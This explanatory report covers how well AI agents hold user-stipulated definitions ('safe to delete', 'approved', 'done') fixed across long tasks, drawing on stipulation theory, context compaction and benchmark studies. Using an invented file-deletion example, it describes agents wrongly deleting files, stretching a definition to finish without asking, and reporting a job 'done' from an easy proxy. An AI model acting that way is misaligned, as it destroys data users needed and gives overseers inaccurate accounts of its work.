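# Holding stipulated definitions fixed across long agentic tasks

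## What is a stipulated definition, and what does it mean to hold one fixed?

A stipulated definition is a meaning that a person or document assigns to a term for one task or text, whatever the term usually means. Contracts often contain them. Two companies may agree, for example, that "business day" means a weekday on which banks in New York and New Jersey do not close. People who give long jobs to AI agents also stipulate definitions when they tell the agent which files count as "safe to delete", what makes an action "approved", and when it may call the job "done". Without these definitions, a language model would give the phrases their ordinary meanings. The user's definitions replace those meanings for this job only, and the agent has to keep applying them through hours of work and perhaps hundreds of steps.

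### Stipulating and reporting

A dictionary reports how people use a word, so it can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls such definitions descriptive, and a poor fit with existing usage is an objection to them. A stipulative definition doesn't have to fit earlier usage. Hitchcock's *Definition* treats reporting a meaning as offering a hypothesis about usage, and stipulating one as closer to making a request and a promise together (read the word this way, and I will use it this way). A stipulation can therefore be wise or unwise, but not true or false. If a user stipulates what "safe to delete" means for a task, an agent that replies "that isn't what 'safe to delete' means" has mistaken the stipulation for a report.

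Most definitions that users give to agents, though, make an ordinary phrase more precise while keeping its purpose, rather than inventing a meaning from scratch. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. A user who defines "safe to delete" still wants the agent to delete only files that nobody will miss. The stipulated and ordinary meanings therefore agree on most items, so a slip from one to the other is easy to overlook.

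Logicians have worked out what a stipulated definition must do. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has to fix the use of the term, and it has to let anyone translate a sentence containing the term into a sentence without it. Suppose a file is safe to delete when it has gone unopened for 180 days ($U$), has a verified backup ($B$) and has its owner's release ($R$):

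$$\text{Safe}(x) =_{df} U(x) \wedge B(x) \wedge R(x)$$

Under this definition, "file 212 is safe to delete" amounts to three plainer claims about the file, each of which anyone can check against a record. The account also requires that a definition establish nothing new about the world. Defining "safe to delete" doesn't back up any files, so the agent still has to check whether they are backed up.

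In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal turned the translation requirement into a practical rule of mentally substituting the definition whenever the defined word comes up. He wanted to prevent people from giving two things the same name and then applying to one what is true only of the other. An agent following this rule with a list of files would ask about days, backup and release before each deletion, and never whether the file seems safe to delete.

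The logicians' account is harder to apply to words that are already in use. The encyclopedia entry gets its clean results partly by assuming a language in which the term does not occur before its definition. Its example is "raimex", a made-up word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, so only the definition can guide how people use it. With "done" or "approved", existing habits of use are always available as a second guide, which the theory leaves out by assumption.

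Hitchcock's guideline to abide by your commitments binds people to a stipulation once they have accepted it. He describes two ways of breaking it. A writer may use the defined word in another sense, or may use a different word for the same thing. An agent whose notes begin to mention "stale files" has done the second, and has also brought in the ordinary meaning of "stale". Hitchcock adds a subtler version, in which the writer keeps the technical sense but benefits from the ordinary one. For example, test designers call a test "reliable" if it gives consistent results, but most parents who read that a school mathematics test is "reliable" will take this as praise for its dependability.

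*On Stipulation*, a paper in the *European Journal of Philosophy*, argues that a successful stipulation entitles both speaker and audience to draw certain inferences and bars both from denying that entitlement. Suppose card players agree to skip the turn of anyone who draws a diamond. A player who draws one and plays on is open to criticism. But a player may still object that the rule makes the game too much a matter of luck, because, on the paper's account, a stipulation has to serve ends that the players share. The paper opposes the more common view among philosophers, that stipulators settle the matter by fiat. On either view, an agent may not quietly change a meaning the user has stipulated. It can point out that 180 days is a bad threshold for tax records, but it can't apply 90 days instead.

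### Agents, context and compaction

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a mailbox or a database. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent more simply as a model using tools in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the output as text, and the model reads that text and writes the next command.

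The context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next output, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. Engineers measure its maximum size, the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). Several current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of a million tokens according to Anthropic, and the model's own reasoning counts towards the total. A definition the user typed at the start can therefore guide the nine-hundredth step only if its text is still in the context or has been carried forward in a summary or a file of notes.

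When a long task outgrows the context window, the system compacts the agent's earlier history, replacing it with a shorter version, usually a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A definition could easily be lost this way, because the agent may not use it for a hundred steps and then need it to decide whether to delete a file.

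Compaction works differently from one system to the next. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way for developers to keep the latest turns word for word, which does little for a definition given in the first message. The overview also advises developers to write their own summarising prompt when the default one drops something that a later turn needs. Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts compaction by default at 90% of the context window. Its standard prompt asks for the task overview, the current state, discoveries and next steps, among other things. OpenAI's server-side compaction service produces an encrypted item that is not meant for people to read, so a user cannot open it and check whether "safe to delete" was preserved. A later section covers measurements of how often definitions and instructions get lost this way.

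### Four hundred files

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a user asks an agent to clear a store of 400 files and gives it three definitions.

- "Safe to delete" means that nobody has opened the file for 180 days, that it has a verified backup, and that its owner has released it.
- "Approved" means that the user has typed APPROVE and the batch number.
- "Done" means that every listed file is either deleted or logged with a reason, and that the log matches the store.

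By the ordinary meaning, 120 of the files look disposable because they have names like "old_draft_2" and are generally untidy. Only 70 meet the stipulated definition, and 55 are in both groups.

| | Meets the definition | Does not meet it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks disposable | 55 | 65 | 120 |
| Does not look disposable | 15 | 265 | 280 |
| Total | 70 | 330 | 400 |

If the agent reverts completely to the ordinary meaning, it deletes 65 files it should have kept and keeps 15 it should have deleted. The 65 might include a rough draft that somebody opened last week, and the 15 might include a polished final report that its owner released a year ago. These 80 files are the diverging cases, the items that the two meanings classify differently. Only they show which meaning the agent used, because an agent with the wrong meaning still handles the other 320 correctly. A user who spot-checked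 ten files at random would have about one chance in ten of seeing no diverging case and concluding that everything was in order, even though 65 of the agent's 120 deletions were wrong.

The job is also long enough for compaction to matter. Checking three conditions on each of 400 files takes 1,200 lookups. If each lookup adds 500 tokens, the results alone come to 600,000 tokens. That fits in a million-token window, but sample code from OpenAI starts compaction at 200,000 tokens, and at that setting the agent would compact its context about three times before finishing.

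A definition differs from a standing instruction, which is a rule the user gives once that applies to all later steps, such as "Delete only what is safe to delete, and only in approved batches." The definitions fix what the words in that instruction cover. An agent that loses the definitions can repeat the instruction faithfully, act on it at every step, and still delete the 65 files. Much of the research on long tasks tests standing instructions. It provides evidence about whether early text survives and still affects what the agent does, but it can't by itself show that a familiar word has kept an unfamiliar sense.

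### Four ways to fail

If the agent deletes one of the 65, it may be because the definition had left the context. Compaction may have dropped it and left a summary that reads "continue removing files that are safe to delete", which looks like a complete instruction. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a contract in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an exhibit. A separate clause obliges the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks, and a model that sees only that clause cannot tell from it that the term has a narrow meaning. The paper distinguishes following a definition that is present from recognising that one is absent. Retention means the definition is still in the context after compaction. Compliance means the agent's action agrees with the definition, and it needs its own test because an agent can have the definition in view and act against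 it.

That happens when the agent can see the definition but goes by the ordinary meaning anyway. The two meanings can compete inside the model. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) reports experiments on smaller open models in which a prompt defined "doctor" as "forest", and the familiar associate "hospital" still weakened the model's preference for "forest". In the file store, the agent would have the three conditions in its context and still delete "old_draft_2" because it looks like obvious junk.

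A definition can also drift when the agent meets unclear cases. If a virus scanner touched a file last week, does that count as somebody opening it? Is a backup verified if the job ended without an error but nobody has tried to restore from it? The agent is still using the user's definition rather than the ordinary one, but it stretches that definition by settling each doubt in whichever way lets it finish, without asking the user or noting the doubt in the log. Part of the problem may be that the definition left the case open, which a later section discusses. Even so, one lenient reading can become the precedent for the next fifty files.

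With "done", the most likely mistake is to check something easier that usually accompanies being done, instead of checking the definition itself. A coding agent sees its tests pass and reports that the work is complete. The file agent does the same when its last delete command returns without an error, although the log records 68 deletions and 70 files have gone from the store. Either agent might still state the definition of "done" correctly if asked.

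A single wrong deletion will rarely reveal which of these failures caused it. The agent's context at the moment of the deletion shows whether the definition was there. The pattern of errors then helps. An agent that uses the ordinary meaning should make mistakes throughout the 65 files, while one that stretches a boundary should make them mostly on files where the same condition is in doubt, such as the backup. Asking the agent to repeat the definition proves little, because normally only the first kind of failure would keep it from answering correctly.

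Semantic drift is a change, during a task, in how an agent applies a term when nobody has changed its definition. For example, an agent has drifted if it keeps recently opened drafts in the second batch but deletes files just like them in the ninth. If an agent used the term's ordinary meaning from the first file, its failure is not drift, because it never adopted the stipulated definition, and studying long contexts will not explain why.

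### When the user changes the definition

Holding a definition fixed still allows for changing its wording. People often revise stipulations, and Hitchcock gives cases where they did so openly. World Bank researchers raised the daily income that marks "extreme poverty" from $1.25 in 2005 prices to $1.90 in 2011 prices. Ontario's family law counted unmarried partners as "spouses" only if they were a man and a woman, until the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the provision and the legislature wrote "two persons" instead. In both cases, someone with the authority to change the meaning announced a new one, and anyone could tell which meaning applied when.

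The same goes for the file store. If the user writes on the second day that 90 days unopened is enough, the agent should apply 90 from then on. Going back to 180 after the next compaction would be the failure this section describes. A text file in the store with the line "everything in this folder is safe to delete" does not change the definition, because whoever wrote it had no right to set terms for this job. A passing remark from the user, such as "fine, clear out the rest of the old stuff", is harder to interpret. The user could be revising the definition, or could be tired and speaking loosely while the definition still stands. With 65 files at stake, the agent should ask which the user means.

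## Do models follow a definition they can see?

This section covers whether a model applies a definition that sits a line or two above the question, a simpler test than keeping to one over hundreds of steps. Early experiments suggested that models often fail even at this, and that larger models fail more. The best models of 2026 almost always succeed when the prompt is short and plainly announces the new meaning. Weaker models still miss many such items, and experiments on sorting documents have given much worse results, though only with older models. All the experiments in this section test definitions rather than standing instructions, and none involves a long task.

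### Early failures

The best-known test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In Redefine, one of its eleven winning tasks, each prompt gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, followed by a simple question about it. For example, one prompt contains the instruction "Redefine π as 462" and a question about the first digit of π. The options are 4 and 3, and the model's answer is the option it gives the higher probability. The ordinary meaning always leads to the wrong option, so every item is a diverging case. People find the task very easy, and crowd workers who checked a sample agreed with the answer key every time.

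In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's organisers, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, ran Redefine on several families of models. In every family the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in over half the families the largest model did no better than guessing. The organisers' explanation is that larger models rely more on what they learned in training when it conflicts with the prompt.

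Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance recovered at the largest size on six tasks but kept falling on four, including Redefine. Putting a single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on Redefine, and adding step-by-step reasoning to that example raised the largest model's score by only about six more percentage points. The example tells the model to view 998+109 as text and asks for the first digit, which is 9 rather than the 1 that begins the sum. This is closer to an instruction about how to read an expression than to a new meaning for a word, so a Redefine score combines following such instructions with applying new definitions.

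A test with Python code had even worse results. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public code and put a line above each that swaps two of Python's built-in commands. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. Python itself applies these new meanings when the program runs. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the original function and to a version with the two names exchanged to match the swap. Every model gave the original, which was now wrong, the higher probability in every case. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the larger models favored it more strongly.

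Some of this is excusable, because most of these models had learned only to predict text, and programmers usually do write `print(len(x))`. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Two Anthropic models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Hinting at the solution over several rounds of conversation with OpenAI's models didn't work.

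### The same items in 2026

Wu and Xiao gave all 1,244 Redefine items to three recent models. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. DeepSeek's score was closer to guessing than to either GPT model's score. When Wu and Xiao deleted the redefinitions, both GPT models returned to the usual meaning on about 98% of items, so the redefinitions had changed their answers.

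An earlier DeepSeek model did well with a different kind of definition, so DeepSeek's low score doesn't show that its models are bad with definitions in general. Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 96.6% of them correctly when it could see the definition. The right option often shared words with the definition, which made some questions easier, but the model still got 91.1% on 180 questions where a check found no such overlap. These definitions read like entries in a company glossary, which is the kind that users of agents mostly write, whereas in Redefine, a model has to accept things that are plainly false outside the prompt.

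Real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about contract terms and got 84.0% right with the contract's own definition in view. Adding the definition corrected only about half of the errors the model had made without it, and made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors probably come from flawed questions or missing source material. For example, a definition may refer to an exhibit that wasn't supplied. One of the researchers reviewed nine contract questions, chosen partly because other models had disagreed about them, and found six invalid or unanswerable from the source. On a separate set of 671 questions written around particular definitions, accuracy with the original contract wording was 98.2%. Wu and Xiao used a model to sort the 157 unrepaired errors. It attributed 53 to GPT-5.6-terra using a term's usual meaning instead of the contract's, but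 they don't treat its labels as established causes.

So a strong model can nearly always apply a plain definition on request, but these scores don't show why. The model might treat the definition as a rule to obey, or it might just tend to use whatever meaning the prompt mentions. A question with only a definition and no competing instruction can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Translating words with new meanings

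*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, 2026) uses a translation task to test whether models follow a supplied definition or a word's familiar meaning. It assigns new English meanings to each of 150 common Mandarin nouns from five categories (animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments). For example, one prompt defines the word for "programmer" as "apple". The model then translates a sentence containing the word, and a program checks whether the English has the familiar meaning, the supplied one, both or neither.

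In the main experiment, the new meaning came from a different category, and each word appeared in two sentences. One made sense with the familiar meaning ("I became a programmer many years after graduating") and the other with the supplied meaning ("These apples are ripe enough to eat"). Each pairing of word and meaning appeared under five framings, from a bare dictionary entry to an instruction to ignore new rules, for a total of 6,000 prompts per model. Eight of the nine models were smaller and larger open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-LLM and Gemma 3 families, and the ninth was GPT-5.5. All answered without a separate reasoning stage.

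Overall, the models used the supplied meaning in 75.07% of translations and the familiar one in 19.01%. A fifth of the prompts told the model to ignore the new meaning, so the first figure isn't a compliance rate. Without those prompts, it rises to about 79%. A second experiment drew the new meaning from the same category as the familiar one, so that "apple" might mean "red grape" and both meanings fitted the sentence. The models then used the supplied meaning 79.58% of the time, which shows that they weren't adopting it merely to make sense of otherwise absurd sentences.

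| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | All models, different category | All models, same category | GPT-5.5, different category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore any newly created rule | 59.7% | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| Bare dictionary entry | 82.0% | 87.4% | 97.9% |
| A newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% | 82.0% | 98.1% |
| A language game | 71.7% | 77.3% | 96.8% |
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% | 87.9% | 99.8% |

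The percentages are the share of translations that used the supplied meaning. A high percentage is a failure under the "ignore" framing, where seven of the nine models used the supplied meaning more than half the time. Part of the apparent compliance in the other rows must therefore come from a tendency to use a meaning simply because it is in the prompt.

Under that framing, GPT-5.5 used the forbidden meaning in 2.33% of translations when the sentence fitted the old meaning and in 55.83% when it fitted the new one, although the instruction was identical. Without reasoning, the model apparently chose whichever translation made sense. Something similar could happen in the file store if the user withdraws a 90-day threshold but leaves the old text in the context. The model might then apply the withdrawn number whenever it fits the case at hand. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving unsuitable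 entries out of the prompt, since asking a model to ignore them may not be enough.

Across all framings, models used the supplied meaning 85.86% of the time when the sentence supported it and 64.29% of the time when the sentence supported the familiar meaning. A file called "old_draft_2" resembles the second case, because everything visible about it suggests the ordinary meaning of "safe to delete".

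More common words were also harder to redefine. The models used the supplied meaning for 70.92% of high-frequency words, 75.33% of medium-frequency words and 78.97% of rare words. The gap is only about eight percentage points, and the frequencies come from a general collection of Mandarin text, which may not match a given model's training data. Still, users tend to redefine very common words such as "done", "safe" and "approved", which would be among the hardest to redefine if the pattern carries over to English.

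The study also contradicts the old finding about size. In all four open families, the larger model used the supplied meaning more often than the smaller one, with rates ranging from 24.65% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 97.97% for Gemma-3-27B. But the larger models' rates mostly stayed high when they were told to ignore the supplied meaning. Gemma-3-27B still used it in over 90% of those translations, so a user who had just cancelled a definition could not rely on the model to stop using it.

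#### Wording, repetition and reasoning

Replacing "means" with "may mean" cut use of the supplied meaning from 75.07% to 57.34%, and the rate fell for every model. The drop was more than twice as large in sentences that fitted the familiar meaning. Relying less on a tentative definition is sensible, but it also means a definition softened for politeness may not be applied. For example, an agent told that "safe to delete may mean unopened for 180 days" could reasonably judge files by appearance instead.

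Repeating the definition made little difference when the copies were side by side. With one, two, three and five copies between the task and the sentence, the rates were 75.07%, 75.48%, 73.23% and 71.65%. But repetition could harm GPT-5.5's performance. Under the language-game framing, in sentences that fitted the familiar meaning, it used the supplied meaning 93.67% of the time with one copy and 30.83% with five. Wu and colleagues don't explain this drop. One guess is that the model starts to treat a rule stated five times in a row as part of a puzzle.

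Position made more difference. The overall rate was 86.56% with one copy before the task and another after the sentence, compared with 75.48% with two copies together in the middle. The separated copies were also on their own lines, so the layout may explain some of the gain. However, under the "ignore" framing, the same arrangement raised use of the unwanted meaning from 61.94% to 77.83%.

The researchers then let three models reason before answering. GPT-5.5 followed the instructions almost perfectly. When told to ignore the new meaning, it never used that meaning on its own, down from 29.08% of translations, and under the other framings it used the new meaning more than 99% of the time. The Qwen models instead used the new meaning almost every time, whether or not the user wanted it. Their overall rates rose from 56.68% to 98.63% for Qwen3-8B and from 88.43% to 99.55% for Qwen3-32B. Reasoning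 evidently helped GPT-5.5 work out what the user was asking for, but it only made the Qwen models more likely to use the definition they were shown.

Translating one noun in a sentence is very different from running a file store, and most of these models are much weaker than the current best. The useful finding for agents is that a model can use a definition often for more than one reason. A test of whether the model follows the user therefore needs cases where the user has withdrawn a definition as well as cases where it applies.

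### The definition or the label's name?

An agent that sorts files is mostly classifying, deciding whether a label applies to each item. Social scientists give language models the same kind of work when they ask them to label thousands of news reports or party manifestos using a codebook, which is a list of labels with a definition for each. High accuracy doesn't show that the model used the definitions, because it can correctly apply a label like "march" to an article about a march from the name alone.

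Reassigning the definitions separates the two. Suppose a user has the labels ARCHIVE and DISCARD, and the instructions define ARCHIVE as "worthless files to be destroyed" and DISCARD as "valuable records to be kept". Faced with a worthless file, a model that goes by the definitions will answer ARCHIVE, and one that goes by the names will answer DISCARD. With more labels, the researcher moves each definition $d_j$ from its own label $\ell_j$ to another label $\ell_{\pi(j)}$, making sure that none stays where it was:

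$$\pi(j) \neq j \quad \text{for every } j$$

For a text in category $j$, the answer $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ agrees with the supplied definition, $\ell_j$ agrees with the original label, and any other answer agrees with neither. Every item is a diverging case, as in Redefine, but now the model has to handle a whole set of definitions at once.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, did this with reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. Their main model, the small open model Mistral-7B, labelled 1,000 texts from each collection under ten rearrangements. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B labelled 200 texts from each collection under one rearrangement.

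| Texts | Mistral-7B followed the definition | Mistral-7B kept the original label | Llama-3.3-70B followed the definition | Llama-3.3-70B kept the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 10.75% | 55.80% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Political violence | 12.87% | 20.93% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.24% | 30.25% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Both models followed the definition in less than a quarter of cases. Reliance on familiar names explains only some of this. On the violence reports, about 65% of Mistral's answers matched neither the definition nor the original label, so the rearranged codebook seems to have largely disrupted its labeling. Mistral wasn't especially good at this task with the normal codebook either.

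Fine-tuning improved the models' scores without reliably making them better at following definitions. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on texts that people had already labelled, and performance under the normal codebook improved in all six combinations of model and text collection. But when the researchers rearranged the definitions, the models kept the original labels 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Definition-following improved reliably in only one combination, by about two points, and got worse for both models on the protest reports. An agent trained on a company's past filing decisions could likewise score well only until somebody changed the filing rules.

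Worked examples had a large effect. Models often followed the examples when these conflicted with the definitions, but adding examples that matched the definitions could greatly improve their scores. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the definitions of two labels and put similar, already labelled texts in the prompt. They scored the answers against the new definitions from 0 to 1, using a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. On the violence reports, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.392 when the examples still carried the old labels and 0.793 when they matched the new definitions. With every definition rearranged, Mistral's scores rose from almost zero to between 0.485 and 0.704, depending on the collection.

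An earlier audit, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. It tested GPT-4 and three smaller models on four datasets, using every possible arrangement of labels and definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4 scored 0.83 at judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither when the definitions were correctly placed, and an average of 0.74 when they were misplaced. Its scores fell by a larger proportion on the other datasets, from 0.42 to 0.27 for hate speech and from 0.35 to 0.17 for posts about mental health.

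Mohammadi and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models rely heavily on the definitions, although they also conclude that models often default to prior knowledge. The drop is evidence of reliance only if the scores compare the answers with the dataset's original labels. On that scoring, though, a model that followed every misplaced definition would average about −0.2 with three equally common labels. GPT-4's score of 0.74 is far higher, so on this dataset it seems to have mostly relied on the familiar label names. But when the researchers rewrote the definitions to be flatly wrong, for instance by defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true, GPT-4 declined to answer. For an agent with a file store this would be a good outcome, since a user can deal with an objection much more easily than with a silent return to the ordinary meaning.

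The audit results look far worse than the 2026 Redefine scores, but the models and prompts were different. Neither audit included a model as recent as GPT-5.5, let alone GPT-6-astra, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for a current agent. Redefine also tells the model that a meaning is changing, while a rearranged codebook presents definitions that clash with their labels without explanation, and a model may reasonably treat the clash as a mistake. Swapping whole definitions is also a more drastic change than users normally make. They usually move a category's boundary, and Mishra and colleagues say explicitly that their audit doesn't test new boundaries.

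### From one decision to four hundred

Suppose an agent applies its definitions as reliably as GPT-6-astra did on Redefine, at 99.8% per decision, and that its errors are independent, so that a mistake on one file makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The chance of getting through 400 decisions without an error is then

$$0.998^{400} \approx 0.45$$

or about 45%. The average number of errors is 0.8 per job. But this calculation is a bit harsh on the agent, because every Redefine item is a diverging case and only 80 of the 400 files are.

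| Success rate per diverging case | Average errors, if all 400 files diverge | Chance of no error in 400 | Average errors, if 80 files diverge | Chance of no error in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0.8 | 45% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 95.0% | 20 | about 1 in 800 million | 4 | 1.7% |
| 63.0% | 148 | practically none | about 30 | practically none |

At 99.8% accuracy, the agent would usually handle all 80 diverging files correctly, but at 95.0% it almost never would. At the lower rate, it would wrongly delete about three of the 65 files that merely look disposable.

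The 45% estimate is also imprecise, because a score of 99.8% on 1,244 items means only two or three errors. If there were three, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.7% given sampling uncertainty, so the chance of handling 400 diverging cases without an error could be anywhere from about 82% down to 6%.

The bigger problem is the assumption that errors are independent, which is doubtful because errors in these experiments depend on features that many items share. In the translation study, the same model under the same instruction used the unwanted meaning 2% of the time for one sentence and 56% for another. Similarly, if the agent wrongly treats a successful backup job as a verified backup, it will probably do so for every file from that backup. Wu and Xiao also found that a model asked the same question again often repeats its wrong answer, although they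 measured this with the definition withheld.

Clustered errors can change what a user should expect without changing the average error rate. An agent might apply the definition perfectly in 499 jobs out of 500 and use the ordinary meaning throughout the remaining one. It would be right on 99.8% of diverging cases, the same as the agent with independent errors. But 99.8% of its jobs would be flawless, and in the one bad job it would get all 80 diverging files wrong. A benchmark of separate one-line questions can't distinguish these two agents.

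An agent's decisions are also less independent than benchmark items because they share a context. By file 300, the agent may be able to see a log of its 299 earlier verdicts, which looks much like the labelled examples in Mishra and colleagues' prompts. The comparison is only suggestive, because those examples came from human annotators. But if a model treats its own verdicts as it treats those examples, a single lenient reading could become a precedent for later files.

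## Why does the ordinary meaning keep its pull?

A definition in a prompt doesn't change what a model learned in training. In Wang's example from the first section, the model still associates "doctor" with "hospital" after a prompt defines it as "forest", so the word has two associations at once. The new one usually has the stronger effect, which is how strong models could score so well on the tests in the last section. But experiments on small open models show that the old association still receives some probability, usually more when it is stronger. The studies in this section tested definitions, false facts or lists of paired words, but none tested an agent.

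### How a correct answer can hide the problem

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but accuracy reflects only which answer was most probable. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) measured the probabilities themselves. They told Qwen2.5-14B to read one word as another and then had it complete a sentence. For example, it was told to read "letter" as "mouse" and given a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the newly correct word ("letter" in the example) rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the old one ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%.

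The definition clearly worked, but the remaining 2% is hard to interpret because a word can get some probability just by being common or fitting the sentence. To measure the pull of the old meaning, a researcher needs a second prompt that is identical except that the defined word has no strong old meaning.

### "Doctor" means "forest"

Wang modelled such a comparison on the Stroop task, a 1935 psychology experiment in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each item has a familiar word ("doctor"), a target that the prompt assigns to it ("forest") and a distractor related to its ordinary meaning ("hospital"). In the conflict prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model must give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" in both places. Both prompts have the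 same two possible answers, so any general preference for "forest" or "hospital" affects both.

For each prompt, Wang calculates how far the target leads the distractor:

$$S = \log P(\text{target}) - \log P(\text{distractor})$$

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 2.7. Interference is the part of the lead that disappears when the defined word has a competing meaning:

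$$\Delta = \text{average } S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}$$

For the "doctor" item, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B scored 8.03 in the conflict prompt and an average of 16.64 over six neutral control words, a difference of 8.61 nats due to interference. "Forest" was about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital" when the glossary defined "doctor", and about 17 million times as likely when it defined a control word. The model heavily favours "forest" in both cases, so an accuracy test would show no difference.

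This example is more dramatic than most. Wang tested 176 items in four wordings on six open models, five of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions, for a total of 11 settings. Average interference was positive in every setting, from 1.31 nats for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 for the base Qwen2.5-7B, and it varied greatly with the kind of redefinition.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference (nats) | Share of cases with any interference |
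|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | 1.16 | 70% |
| Unrelated word | "apple" means "river" | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another existing sense or name | "jaguar" means "car" | 2.66 | 86% |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | 2.54 | 84% |

The technical senses are probably closest to what users do with "safe to delete", though they don't test moved boundaries either.

Presenting the definition as a rule in a game produced the most interference, at 3.15 nats. A glossary entry produced 2.06, a definition limited to one passage 1.94, and a technical document 1.75. The order changed from model to model, so these results don't clearly favor writing definitions in a technical style. The tuned Gemma-2-9B had 3.46 nats of interference with the game rule and slightly less than zero with the technical wording, while the base version of the same model had more interference with the technical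 wording than with the game rule.

### Stronger associations interfere more

Wang also asked each model for a word related to "doctor" with no definition in the prompt, and measured how much it favored "hospital" over "forest". This gives the strength of the old association without competition. Each extra nat of strength went with 0.20 nats more interference for unrelated words, 0.19 for technical senses, and 0.15 for other existing senses. For opposites the figure was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Opposites may differ because their prompts asked for "a synonym of" the word instead of "a word related to" it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that wording from the effect of using opposites.

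These slopes give a rough idea of how much of the old meaning survives a definition. If a definition added a fixed amount of evidence to an unchanged association, the slope would be one, because each extra nat of association would shift the result a full nat toward the old meaning. If the definition replaced the association, the slope would be zero. The measured slopes are much closer to zero, so a definition seems to leave perhaps a fifth or less of the old association's influence. The estimate is rough because the slopes come from comparing different words rather than from strengthening the association of a single word.

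Wang suggests that a model could retain some of a word's ordinary meaning by blending the stipulated definition with its earlier expectations, as though the definition were uncertain evidence. That would make sense if the definition were a report of how people use the word, but not if it is a stipulation. The experiments don't show that models work this way.

### What activation patching found

Wang used activation patching to look for the source of the interference. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and revises them layer by layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from these activations, but as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

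Patching tests whether the activations at particular words affect a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites the activations at the chosen words with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards the answer to the first prompt, the activations at those words affect the result.

Wang copied activations from control prompts into conflict prompts, using only opposites such as "small means big" and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The patches went to as many as three places, namely the word being defined ("small"), its new meaning in the definition ("big"), and the defined word again where the question used it. Wang then calculated how much of the lost lead came back:

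$$R = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{conflict}}}{S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}}$$

An $R$ of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an $R$ of 1 means it restored the whole lead. Patching all three places gave an $R$ between 0.92 and 1.06, depending on the model. Patching only the two occurrences of the defined word, which was always the best pair, gave between 0.59 and 0.89 at the same layer.

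Unsurprisingly, the pair did well. The two prompts differ only at those words, so patching them in an early layer is almost the same as typing the bland word instead of "small". The patch at "big" is more interesting because that word appears in both prompts. When Wang took the activation at "big" from a different item and left the other two patches unchanged, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and on average the lead became smaller than with no patch.

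Weakening the old meaning (the distractor) doesn't help if the new one (the target) gets even weaker. The distractor lost support in both versions. The target kept most of its support under the matching patch in four of the five models, but it lost 7.6 to 16.9 nats when the activation came from another item.

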